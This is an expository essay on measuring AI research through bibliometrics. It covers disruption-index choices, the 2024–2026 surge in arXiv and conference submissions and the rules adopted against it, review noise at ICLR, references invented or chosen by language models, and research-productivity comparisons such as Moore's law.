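*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) measures how much results with the disruption index depend on analysts' choices. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible version of a statistical model and examines the spread of the results. Leibel and Bornmann applied the method to whether small teams write more disruptive papers than large ones. They did not test the decline over time, but analysts of the decline have to make most of the same choices.

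Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether larger teams are more or less disruptive. Leibel and Bornmann tested this on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, using 320 models. The models covered every combination of five versions of the disruption index, four citation windows, and four optional steps: controlling for citations, controlling for references, dropping extreme papers, and comparing each author only with themselves. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 models (69%) and significantly more disruptive in 38. The other 60 showed no clear effect.

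The version of the index was one of the three most influential choices. The original counts a later paper in nB if it cites even one of the focal paper's references, though that citation may be a courtesy. The strictest version in the study requires five. The average paper in the sample scored −0.0056 on the original and 0.0026 on the strictest version, so the sample's average is slightly consolidating or slightly disruptive depending on the threshold.

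Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they considered hardest to defend, keeping only those that compared papers by the same author, controlled for citations and used a window of at least ten years. In 58 of the 60 remaining models, larger teams were less disruptive. But the difference between teams of two and teams of seven was only about 5% of a standard deviation, which is too small to guide policy.

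Their sample also shows how incomplete the records are. Of 8.6 million Web of Science publications from 2000 to 2005, only 187,103, about 2%, had every reference linked to another record in the database. Most of these were in biology and medicine. For nearly all other papers, including most AI papers, analysts calculate the index from partial reference lists.

Leibel and Bornmann rejected several choices, including the five-year window that Park and colleagues used, because a paper's disruptiveness score can take more than ten years to settle. An analyst who waits ten years cannot yet score any AI paper published after 2016, including the transformer paper.

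## 2022 to 2026: the surge in submissions and who is behind it

Recent AI papers are too new for the disruption index, but anyone can count them as soon as a month or conference deadline has passed. Counts for 2024 to 2026 show a surge in submissions, which could come from more authors, more papers per author, or both.

### Submissions to arXiv and the conferences

arXiv received 9,869 submissions on all subjects in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to an announcement on its blog, Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). In October 2026 it received 42,152, a record, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. Monthly submissions took about 7.5 years to double before September 2024 and about two years after it. Two of the largest AI conferences have grown even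 faster.

| Series | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, submissions per month | September 2016 to September 2024 | 9,869 to 20,569 | 7.5 years |
| arXiv, submissions per month | September 2024 to September 2026 | 20,569 to 40,363 | 2.1 years |
| NeurIPS, submitted papers | 2021 to 2025 | 9,122 to 21,575 | 3.2 years |
| NeurIPS, submitted papers | 2025 to 2026 | 21,575 to 30,709 | 2.0 years |
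| ICLR, reviewed papers | 2023 to 2026 | 4,833 to 18,791 | 1.5 years |
| ICLR, reviewed papers | 2026 to 2027 | 18,791 to 40,458 | 11 months |

The NeurIPS figures come from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) and the ICLR figures from *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), both by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei. Authors submit to ICLR the year before the conference, so the papers for ICLR 2027 date from 2026.

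The NeurIPS series counts every submitted paper, while the ICLR series counts only papers with public review scores. The difference can be large. Arbuzov and colleagues expected more than 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027, of which 40,458 had scores by early November. The two series can also count the same paper twice, because authors withdrew a quarter of the papers reviewed for ICLR 2025 and could submit them to the next conference.

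arXiv's AI categories were already doubling every 1.9 years between 2015 and 2020. After 2024, arXiv as a whole, including physics and mathematics, began to grow at about that rate, probably in large part because of AI papers. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new rules, writes that submissions to its "artificial intelligence" category grew more than sixfold in the two years after 2024.

Gault (2026), in a news report on the same announcement, applies the sixfold increase to all of computer science, which is hardly possible. arXiv's monthly submissions rose by 19,794 in the two years. Unless other subjects shrank, a group that grew sixfold can have had at most about 3,960 monthly submissions at the start, or 19% of the total. But computer science had about 38% of the papers in arXiv's main subjects between 2010 and 2025, according to Li, Niu and colleagues' *Behind the Paper Explosion*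 (2026), and its share was growing.

### arXiv's new rules

Volunteer moderators check that each paper submitted to arXiv is scholarly and in the right category. Submissions in September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

arXiv has tightened its rules several times in a year. In October 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, because language models had made such papers easy to produce. On 21 January 2026 it began to require first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Until then an email address from a university or research institute had been enough. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to reduce fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning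 Space (2026). In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain invented references, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported.

The most controversial rule took effect on 1 October 2026. It limits each submitter, across all subjects, to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Moderators had previously limited prolific submitters at their own discretion. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

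Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave the reason in a statement that Gault quotes. He said a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "salami" papers, which split one study into several articles.

Avasthi argues that if a few authors cause the problem, the remedy should target them. The cap counts only the person who clicks "submit", so a paper mill (a business that sells fake research papers) can rotate submitters. The limit instead affects a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters. A rejected paper still uses up one of the two places, which discourages authors from sending anything a moderator might dislike. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to check papers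 with AI and to process those that link to their data and code faster. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also expected large collaborations to get round the cap by having different members submit.

October was the first month under the cap, and submissions still rose 4.4% from September. But October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose only 1.1%, compared with the roughly 3% a month that a two-year doubling time implies. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, though one month is too little to tell. The total also doesn't show whether moderators received fewer bad papers, which was the purpose of the rule.

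### More authors or more papers from each?

Limiting submissions per author can substantially slow growth only if prolific authors are responsible for it. Li and colleagues tested whether they are, using computer science papers from 2010 to 2025.

They began with fractional counting, in which the authors of a paper share the credit for it equally. Each author of a four-author paper gets a quarter of a paper. The shares of all authors in a year add up to the number of papers, so

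P = A × Q

where *P* is the number of papers, *A* is the number of people with at least one paper that year and *Q* is the average credit per person. If *P* grows, then *A*, *Q* or both must have grown. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(P1/P0) = ln(A1/A0) + ln(Q1/Q0)

Dividing both sides by the left-hand term gives the share of growth that comes from each factor.

Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the number of computer science papers on arXiv rose 12.2-fold. The number of authors rose 14.3-fold, while output per author, measured as average credit, fell by 15%. On a log scale, the increase in authors accounted for 106% of the growth in papers and the change in output per author for −6%. From 2022 to 2025, the first years of ChatGPT, authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth and output per author for 1.1%.

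Output per author fell even though publication lists grew longer. The average author's name appeared on 53% more papers a year, up from 1.54 at the start to 2.36 at the end, but the average number of authors per paper rose 80%, from 2.64 to 4.75. If two people who each wrote one paper alone start putting both names on both papers, each can list two papers, but their output per person is unchanged.

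The same pattern appears at ICLR, where submissions grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025 and the number of submitting authors grew 25-fold. This is useful confirmation because arXiv's growth comes partly from researchers becoming more likely to post their papers there. From 2010 to 2023, arXiv's computer science papers increased 12.3-fold while the journal and conference papers in DBLP only doubled, and the share of DBLP authors with a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points. Roughly three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.

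The fastest-growing groups were people with no earlier publications on record and people who had published only in other fields. Both groups were about 20 times as large in 2024 as in 2010, while the group of newcomers with earlier computer science papers was about seven times as large. Of the 2024 newcomers from other fields, 39.6% had published mostly in medicine and the life sciences and 35.3% in engineering.

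### What the average hides

Average output can stay the same even when individual output changes a lot. Li's team sorted everyone who posted a computer science paper in 2021 or 2025 into four groups. The last column of the table is the number of authors times the change in their average credit.

| Group | Authors | Average credit, 2021 | Average credit, 2025 | Change in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
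| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | +19,700 |
| First paper after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | +66,900 |
| Back after an absence | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | +18,000 |
| Active in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | −29,900 |
| Everyone | 155,620, then 308,583 | 0.498 | 0.493 | +74,700 |

Average output per author fell by 1% from 2021 to 2025, so under the formula all the growth comes from the larger number of authors. But authors active in both years raised their output by 41.3%, which added about 19,700 papers, a quarter of the net increase. Without that increase, the average would have fallen by 14%. The average did not rise because two thirds of the authors in 2025 were newcomers, who averaged about a third of a paper each.

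Some of the 41.3% gain would have happened without any new tools, because a doctoral student in 2021 might be leading a research group by 2025 and be listed on all of its papers. The gains were also very uneven. Among the 5% of researchers with the most first-author papers in 2018–2020, Li and colleagues followed those still active in 2021 and 2025. These researchers' average output rose by about a third while the median stayed at two papers a year, so a minority produced most of the increase. Across all authors, the Gini coefficient of fractional output rose by 11.3% between 2021 and 2025, its largest four-year increase since 2010.

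Even so, prolific authors wrote only a small share of the papers. In 2025, the 2,512 people with more than four papers' worth of credit made up 0.8% of authors and accounted for 11% of papers. A cap that halved their output would have cut the total by less than 6%, even if nobody else had made up the difference. The cap may ease moderators' workload, but it is unlikely to reverse arXiv's growth.

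A weakness of the decomposition as an account of who is behind the surge is that it depends on who appears in author lists. Adding a colleague's name as a courtesy increases *A* without increasing the amount of research. In 2025, 90.3% of authors with less than a quarter of a paper's credit had only one paper, which listed at least five authors. As a check, Li's team credited each paper entirely to its first author, and the number of first authors still explained 91.1% of the growth from 2022 to 2025.

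It also can't show why there are more authors. If a hospital doctor writes a first computer science paper that would have been impossible without a language model to produce the code and the English, the paper counts as author growth. Language models could therefore have had a large effect even though nearly all the growth came from an increase in authors.

### Submissions per author in 2026

In its October 2026 announcement, arXiv said that preprint repositories were seeing a sharp increase in "submissions per author, per month". Li's team, whose finding seems to be the opposite, counted papers that arXiv had posted, whereas arXiv counts submissions, including those its moderators reject. Authors who submit many bad papers would appear much more in arXiv's count than in Li's. arXiv also has to handle each paper as a whole submission, however many authors share it.

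The decomposition ends with 2025, before arXiv reached 40,000 submissions a month and before ICLR's reviewed papers more than doubled. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of computer science authors on arXiv grew by about 19% a year. Two more years at that rate would bring 41% more authors, but arXiv's submissions rose by 96% between September 2024 and September 2026. To account for that rise, submissions per author would have to increase by nearly 40%, or new authors would have to arrive much faster than before. The comparison is rough because the author figures cover only computer science, while the submission figures cover all subjects. The number of authors in mathematics and physics was growing more slowly, so using author growth for the whole of arXiv would leave more of the rise unexplained.

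### Do language models raise individual output?

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of language models on individual researchers' output. They followed 168,553 authors from January 2022 to July 2024 on three preprint servers, arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). They used a program to look for signs of a language model's style in each abstract, and dated an author's adoption to the month of their first flagged abstract. They then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among non-adopters. After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

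Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) object in their *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this way of dating adoption produces gains even if language models have no effect. The program can flag an author only in months when they post something, and is most likely to do so when they post a lot. The months before adoption contain no flagged papers by definition, so they look less productive than they should.

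Suppose an author's papers appear at random at a constant average rate, and the program flags a random quarter of them. The months before the first flag contain only unflagged papers, so they average three quarters of the normal number. Later months contain both flagged and unflagged papers. Output therefore seems to rise by a third, from 75% to 100% of normal, which is close to the 36.2% increase found on arXiv.

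Renault and colleagues simulated authors whose productivity never changed and got a similar false gain. They then repeated the original analysis on arXiv data in three ways that removed any real signal of language models: flagging papers at random, flagging papers that contained neutral keywords, and using only papers from before ChatGPT. Each time, output seemed to rise after "adoption". *PNAS* has since published the objection, according to RITM, a research centre at Paris-Saclay University.

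The original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They tried other estimates and still found a positive association between language model use and output, while the same tests showed no gain in data from before ChatGPT. They also pointed out that their first paper had warned against interpreting the size of the gain as the effect of language models. The reply suggests that some association is real, but the original percentages are no longer a good guide to its size, because a similar method finds gains even with meaningless flags.

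*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) avoids the dating problem by using changes in word frequencies to estimate how much text in whole groups of papers was machine-modified. It covers 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Language models' share of the text grew fastest in computer science. It was also higher in shorter papers, in crowded research areas and in papers by first authors who post preprints often. The link with frequent posting could mean that the tools help people write more, or that people who write a lot have more use for them.

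### What an acceptance still tells

Hiring committees and funders treat acceptance at a leading conference as evidence that a paper is good. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated how much that evidence has weakened at ICLR as submissions grew, using the scores reviewers gave before authors could respond.

They defined a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgements have in common. They then compared how much the reviews of one paper differ from one another with how much papers differ in quality. The ratio of these two variances is the review noise, and it determines the correlation between two reviews of the same paper:

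correlation = 1 / (1 + noise)

The noise rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19. The team then simulated each year's conference using that year's noise, number of reviews and rating scale. Each simulated conference accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average scores.

| Year | Reviewed papers | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Accepted papers that fresh reviewers would accept again | Top-tenth papers rejected |
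|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

If ICLR had picked papers at random, new reviewers would have accepted 32% of the same papers. Its selection is therefore still far from random, but in the simulation ICLR rejected one in eight of the best papers in 2023 and one in four in 2027.

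Noise rose up to 2025 because papers became harder to tell apart, not because reviewers were careless. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023. But the share of scores that meant "clear accept" fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten scores were one of the two marginal ones on either side of the threshold. Authors may have submitted more middling papers, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give high scores. The ratings are consistent with either explanation.

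The sharp fall in 2027 has a different cause. ICLR collected about 3.1 reviews per paper instead of about four, and it replaced its six-score scale with a four-score one. As a result, 21% of the simulated papers tied at the cutoff. The share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points that year. The rise in noise accounts for only 0.7 points, and the other 4.7 come from having fewer reviews and a coarser scale. If ICLR made these changes because reviewing was strained, the extra papers made selection less accurate mainly through that strain.

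These figures rest on strong assumptions. A prejudice shared by reviewers counts as quality in the model, and the simulation breaks ties at random. The data for 2026 and 2027 are snapshots taken before the scores were final. Most importantly, the simulation uses only first-round scores to decide which papers are accepted, whereas at the real conference authors reply, reviewers discuss and an area chair decides. The noise in final scores showed no trend from 2018 to 2025.

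Arbuzov and colleagues argue that discussion can make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. In 2025, reviewers raised 30% of their scores and lowered 1.5%. When the team added such changes to the simulation without any new information about the papers, reviewers agreed more, but the share of well-chosen papers fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies do contain information, so the real process probably does better. A 2021 test at NeurIPS suggests that the improvement is small. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

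Acceptance would also become less exclusive, even with perfect reviewing. If ICLR accepts 32% of the papers it reviews for 2027, it will publish about 12,900, more than two and a half times the number it reviewed for 2023.

### Limits at the conferences

The conferences have adopted limits too. ICLR 2027 allowed each author at most 20 submissions, and the computer vision conference CVPR allows 25. ICLR also let authors who had never published at a major venue submit only one paper that had no qualified reviewer among its authors.

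In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, the same team simulated such limits. The cap of 20 would make little difference, because fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors had exceeded it the year before. The rule for new authors blocked 3.6% of papers. Authors who had entered in the latest round led 76% of the blocked papers, though they made up only 29% of authors and were simulated with the same range of ability as everyone else. A stricter limit of two papers per lead author reduced submissions by 24%, but also held back about 6% of the papers in the top 3%.

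Li and colleagues are more hopeful about newcomers, because growth in the number of authors also adds potential reviewers. They recommend training new reviewers and recognizing experience gained in other fields or outside arXiv. There are still too few qualified reviewers, though. About a fifth of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 had no author who could serve as one.

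## 2022 to 2026: references chosen or invented by language models

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Some of those papers may not exist. Even when a paper is real, the model chose it and may also have written the sentence describing it.

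### Invented references

A language model without a search tool writes references as it writes any other text, by predicting likely words, so it may attach a real researcher's name to a plausible title and a well-known conference. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from the newer GPT-4 did not exist. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and found rates of nonexistent references from 14% to 95%.

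In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models generated 69,557 references on request. References that at least three models produced were much more accurate than the rest, at 95.6%. Agreement between models is therefore a good filter, but it is presumably most common for famous papers, so authors who relied on it would cite those papers even more.

To find out how many invented references reach print, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL in 2024 and 2025. A program extracted about 742,000 references, kept those that mentioned arXiv or the ACL conferences, and searched four databases for each title. It scored the similarity of two titles as

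1 − d/L

where *d* is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. The program flagged a reference if no title in the databases scored at least 0.9. For a 60-character title, that means more than six changes.

The program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and the team then searched for them by hand. They called a reference invented if they could not find the cited paper, or if at least two important details were wrong. They stopped checking a paper after finding one invented reference.

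| Conference | Papers | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2024 | 1,561 | 2 | 0.1% |
| ACL 2024 | 2,721 | 7 | 0.3% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 2,954 | 11 | 0.4% |
| NAACL 2025 | 1,929 | 35 | 1.8% |
| ACL 2025 | 4,510 | 86 | 1.9% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |
| Total | 17,842 | 295 | 1.7% |

Most flags were false alarms, often because the software had misread a title. Only 5% of papers with one flag had an invented reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. The true total is probably higher than 295, since the search skipped references to other venues.

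NeurIPS has the same problem. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for 2025. Its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 into five types:

| Type | Cases | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | Nothing matches a real work |
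| Partial corruption | 27 | Real details, such as the authors, appear with false ones |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A working link or arXiv number leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | The model left a template unfilled, with "Firstname Lastname" as the author |
| Semantic | 1 | The title suits the subject, but no such paper exists |

Four papers had between 4 and 13 invented references each, and the other 49 had one or two. Ansari classified all the references alone and gave each one both a primary and a secondary type of error. This made it almost certain that every reference would be counted as combining several kinds of error, as Ansari reports. Ansari suggests that these combinations helped the references get past reviewers.

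In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021 and checked 464 suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. A single paper can noticeably change numbers this small, and one paper at another conference had seven of the 30.

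In 17 of the 30 cases, the title was real but other details, usually the authors, were false. Sakai and colleagues searched by title alone, which would not flag these references, so their count may miss many of them.

### Old errors and new ones

Bad references existed before language models. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references from eight AI and computer security conferences. From 2020 to 2024, about 0.9% of papers had at least one reference that was untraceable or had a seriously wrong title. The share rose to 1.6% in 2025. Some errors spread by copying. Sixteen papers cited AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under the wrong title, possibly because the "cite" button on the reviewing website OpenReview supplied it. Google Scholar showed 220 citations to that title. If a database treats the wrong title as a separate paper, the real one loses those citations.

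In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The share without a match was stable until late 2022. They treated that level as the baseline for ordinary errors and attributed the rise since then to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% on PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Extending the trend to December, they estimated that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

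The average arXiv paper in the audit had about 30 references, so 0.39% means one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. GPTZero found one for every 48 NeurIPS papers. Those papers had passed peer review, and people had confirmed each invented reference. The arXiv figure is an excess of unmatched titles, which could include some real but obscure works.

Zhao and colleagues have other evidence that language models are responsible. The excess was larger in arXiv subjects where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and it was spread over many papers with a few bad references each. When an invented reference named real people, they had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the people named in comparable real references, so credit for papers that don't exist tended to go to more established researchers.

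Sakai and colleagues found an invented paper listed in Google Scholar, where an author who searched for the title could mistake it for a real paper and cite it too.

### Which real papers models choose

Better tools may reduce the number of invented references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus and found that they almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify each one with ordinary code. But a model can still choose badly among real papers.

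*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* studied that choice separately. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts, invented new author names, reassigned the years at random and hid the citation counts. Each of 120 prompts gave a model 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and asked for a short review or position paper with at most ten references. The researchers tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

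The concentration index was the Herfindahl index, here the sum of the papers' squared shares of citations. If all 120 papers received the same number of citations, the index would be 1/120, or 0.0083. If 12 papers shared all the citations equally, it would be 1/12, or 0.083. Random choice gave 0.0091, which is above 0.0083 because some papers get extra citations by luck. The models' choices gave values between 0.0120 and 0.0157.

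One divided by the index gives the number of equally cited papers that would produce the same score. That number is 120 when citations are spread evenly, 110 when papers are chosen at random, and between 64 and 83 for the models. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of the models' citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice.

The models largely favoured the same papers. A model's preference for a paper was measured as how much more or less often than chance it cited that paper. These preferences had an average correlation of 0.65 between models, or 0.71 after correction for noise. The corrected correlation was 0.77 to 0.83 for models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 for models from different companies. Mixing all eleven models equally would therefore remove only 28% of the excess concentration.

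The preference came mostly from the title and abstract. When the researchers moved these to a different invented author and year, the models still tended to cite them. The models also tended to prefer papers on core methods to papers on applications.

The limit of ten references produced much of the effect, since in trials without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. Eight human experts also did 53 of the prompts, and their choices were no more concentrated than random selection would produce. But one of them did 41 of the 53, so the comparison is weak evidence about specialists in general.

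Eight of the models then continued into the simulation described earlier. In each round, the model's 120 newly written papers were added to the catalogue, which held 1,440 by the twelfth round. In the last round, the most-cited tenth of papers received 31–40% of the citations. Even random choice would have given 29%, because the catalogue grew while the number of citations stayed about the same. The gap between the models and random choice was no wider than at the start. The Gini coefficient also rose over the rounds, probably partly for the same reason.

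Real papers became rare as the catalogue grew. By the last round, they received only about 16% of all citations, even though the models cited a real paper 63% of the times they were shown one, up from 33%. The simulation covered one topic and had no literature search and no author to reject a model's suggestions.

The pattern differs in published papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* compared authors' references before and after they appeared to start using a model. Afterward, relative to non-users, they cited works that were 0.38 years younger and no more highly cited. The paper overestimated the gains in output, but that flaw should matter less here because it affects how many papers authors seem to write, not what they cite.

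*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with AI help had longer and more varied reference lists, though it warns that a broader search does not guarantee a better selection. Longer lists also add to citation inflation. Zhao and colleagues found one sign of concentration in real papers. When a paper contained unmatched references, its genuine ones also favoured prominent authors. Both findings can be right, because authors who leave invented references in their papers are probably less careful than most users of language models.

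### Less criticism

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared how people and models cite at the same point in a paper. They hid 63,944 sentences containing citations, one at a time, in 1,746 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL 2025. For each one, they gave six models the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of missing references. Each model wrote a replacement sentence and proposed one real paper for each missing reference. Another model then labelled each original and replacement sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

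The human sentences were 21% supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. Only 11–17% of the models' sentences were contrasting. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's version was also contrasting in 35–51% of cases and supporting in 13–31%. The models changed supporting sentences to contrasting ones in only 4–8% of cases.

Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the neighbouring sentences may not show that the authors disagreed with a rival. But uncertainty alone would be expected to produce neutral sentences, and five of the six models wrote more supporting sentences than people did. Giving one model live web search made almost no difference.

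The models also proposed different papers than the authors did. In supporting sentences, the models' choices had up to 4.5 times as many citations, and in contrasting sentences they were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. The citing papers all appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have known the newest competing work, although Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among older works.

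Between 7% and 10% of the human citations went to work by the authors themselves or their direct co-authors, compared with 0.5–1.6% of the models' citations. The models did not see the authors' names, so they had little chance of citing such work. Liu and colleagues suggest that models could introduce authors to work outside their own circle, though someone using a model to write a real paper would probably add their own work.

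A change in tone does not alter a citation count, but it would make graphs that label references by purpose show less disagreement than the authors intended.

### arXiv's one-year ban

The ban that arXiv announced in May 2026 applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a model's output. It does not forbid AI tools, The Next Web notes. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv gave examples of such evidence, including invented references and leftover notes from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. When a paper contains such evidence, Dietterich wrote in the announcement, quoted by 404 Media, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

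Dietterich said that after the year ends, authors must get new papers accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026), under which authors can ask for reinstatement and only some must first submit peer-reviewed work. That restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, but it would leave a collaboration with thousands of members to find and punish whoever posted the paper.

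Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. The audit by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the ban would also affect many other authors, because most of the increase came from papers with only a small share of unmatched references.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule. Thousands of papers a year could break it, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punished only a few violations, careless authors would have little to fear. Checking references is also slow; Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to verify 2,530 suspicious ones.

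arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, but Sigurðsson said such tools soon become outdated as AI improves and users adapt. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of invented references had been getting past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Journals did little better, as 85% of the unmatched references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints were still there in the published versions.

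Penalties for invented references could also punish the wrong mistake, because an author can copy one from Google Scholar without using a language model. Sakai and colleagues therefore recommend automatic checks before submission instead of immediate penalties.

### Citations as evidence

Invented references are the best-measured of these effects, but they are still too rare to distort most citation counts. Even on arXiv in August 2025, they made up about one reference in 250. Most point to papers that do not exist, so they add nothing to any real paper's count, though they can mislead readers and inflate a famous author's record.

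The real papers that language models choose to cite could matter much more than the references they invent, because a model's choice could affect any reference. But the evidence that models concentrate citations and soften criticism comes from experiments in which no author reviewed the output. Published papers written with language models tend to cite newer work and have longer reference lists, but nobody has measured what share of their references a model chose.

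If that share becomes large, citation counts will be weaker evidence even when every reference is real. A hundred citations now reflect decisions by many authors, who influence one another but also disagree. If most of them accept suggestions from a few models with similar preferences, a hundred citations will reflect far fewer independent judgements.

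## From 2020: comparing paper counts with measured progress in AI

Paper counts are an imperfect measure of progress in AI, because papers can multiply without AI improving and companies can build better systems without publishing. Comparing papers with progress requires a measure of results and a measure of the effort behind them. Economists had already tried this for other technologies, and the best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

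### Research productivity and Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the result / effective number of researchers

The result is something measurable, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop. The effective number of researchers is a field's research and development spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of them the money could hire. Spending on equipment therefore also counts as effort, and less talented researchers count for less if they earn less.

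"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) uses Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as its main example. The number of transistors grew fairly steadily, by about 35% a year, from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years.

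The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. In the working paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), it is 8 if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. It is 26 under a broader definition that gives less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips. For Intel alone it is 347, mainly because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Measuring AI research through one company that started small would overstate its growth in the same way.

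The team also found that research productivity had fallen by about 5% a year for crop yields and 41-fold since the 1930s for the whole US economy.

One objection is that there was never any reason to expect a constant number of researchers to produce exponential growth. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. Doubling that density is a much bigger step than the first doubling was, so it is unsurprising that it takes more people. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the economist Matt Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, illustrates the point with cooks. If they invent one recipe a year, their stock grows by 10% when they have ten recipes and by 1% when they have a hundred, though inventing a recipe has become no harder. Kang's index of knowledge fits this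 view because it grew in nearly a straight line.

Clancy replies that economic growth models already allow for this. They assume that researchers' tools improve along with the economy, so the same number of people can add more each year. He also points out that people have come to expect steady percentage growth in computers and medicine. The objection does change the meaning of the 18-fold fall in research productivity. Keeping up Moore's law takes far more effort than it used to, but each researcher may still add at least as many transistors as before.

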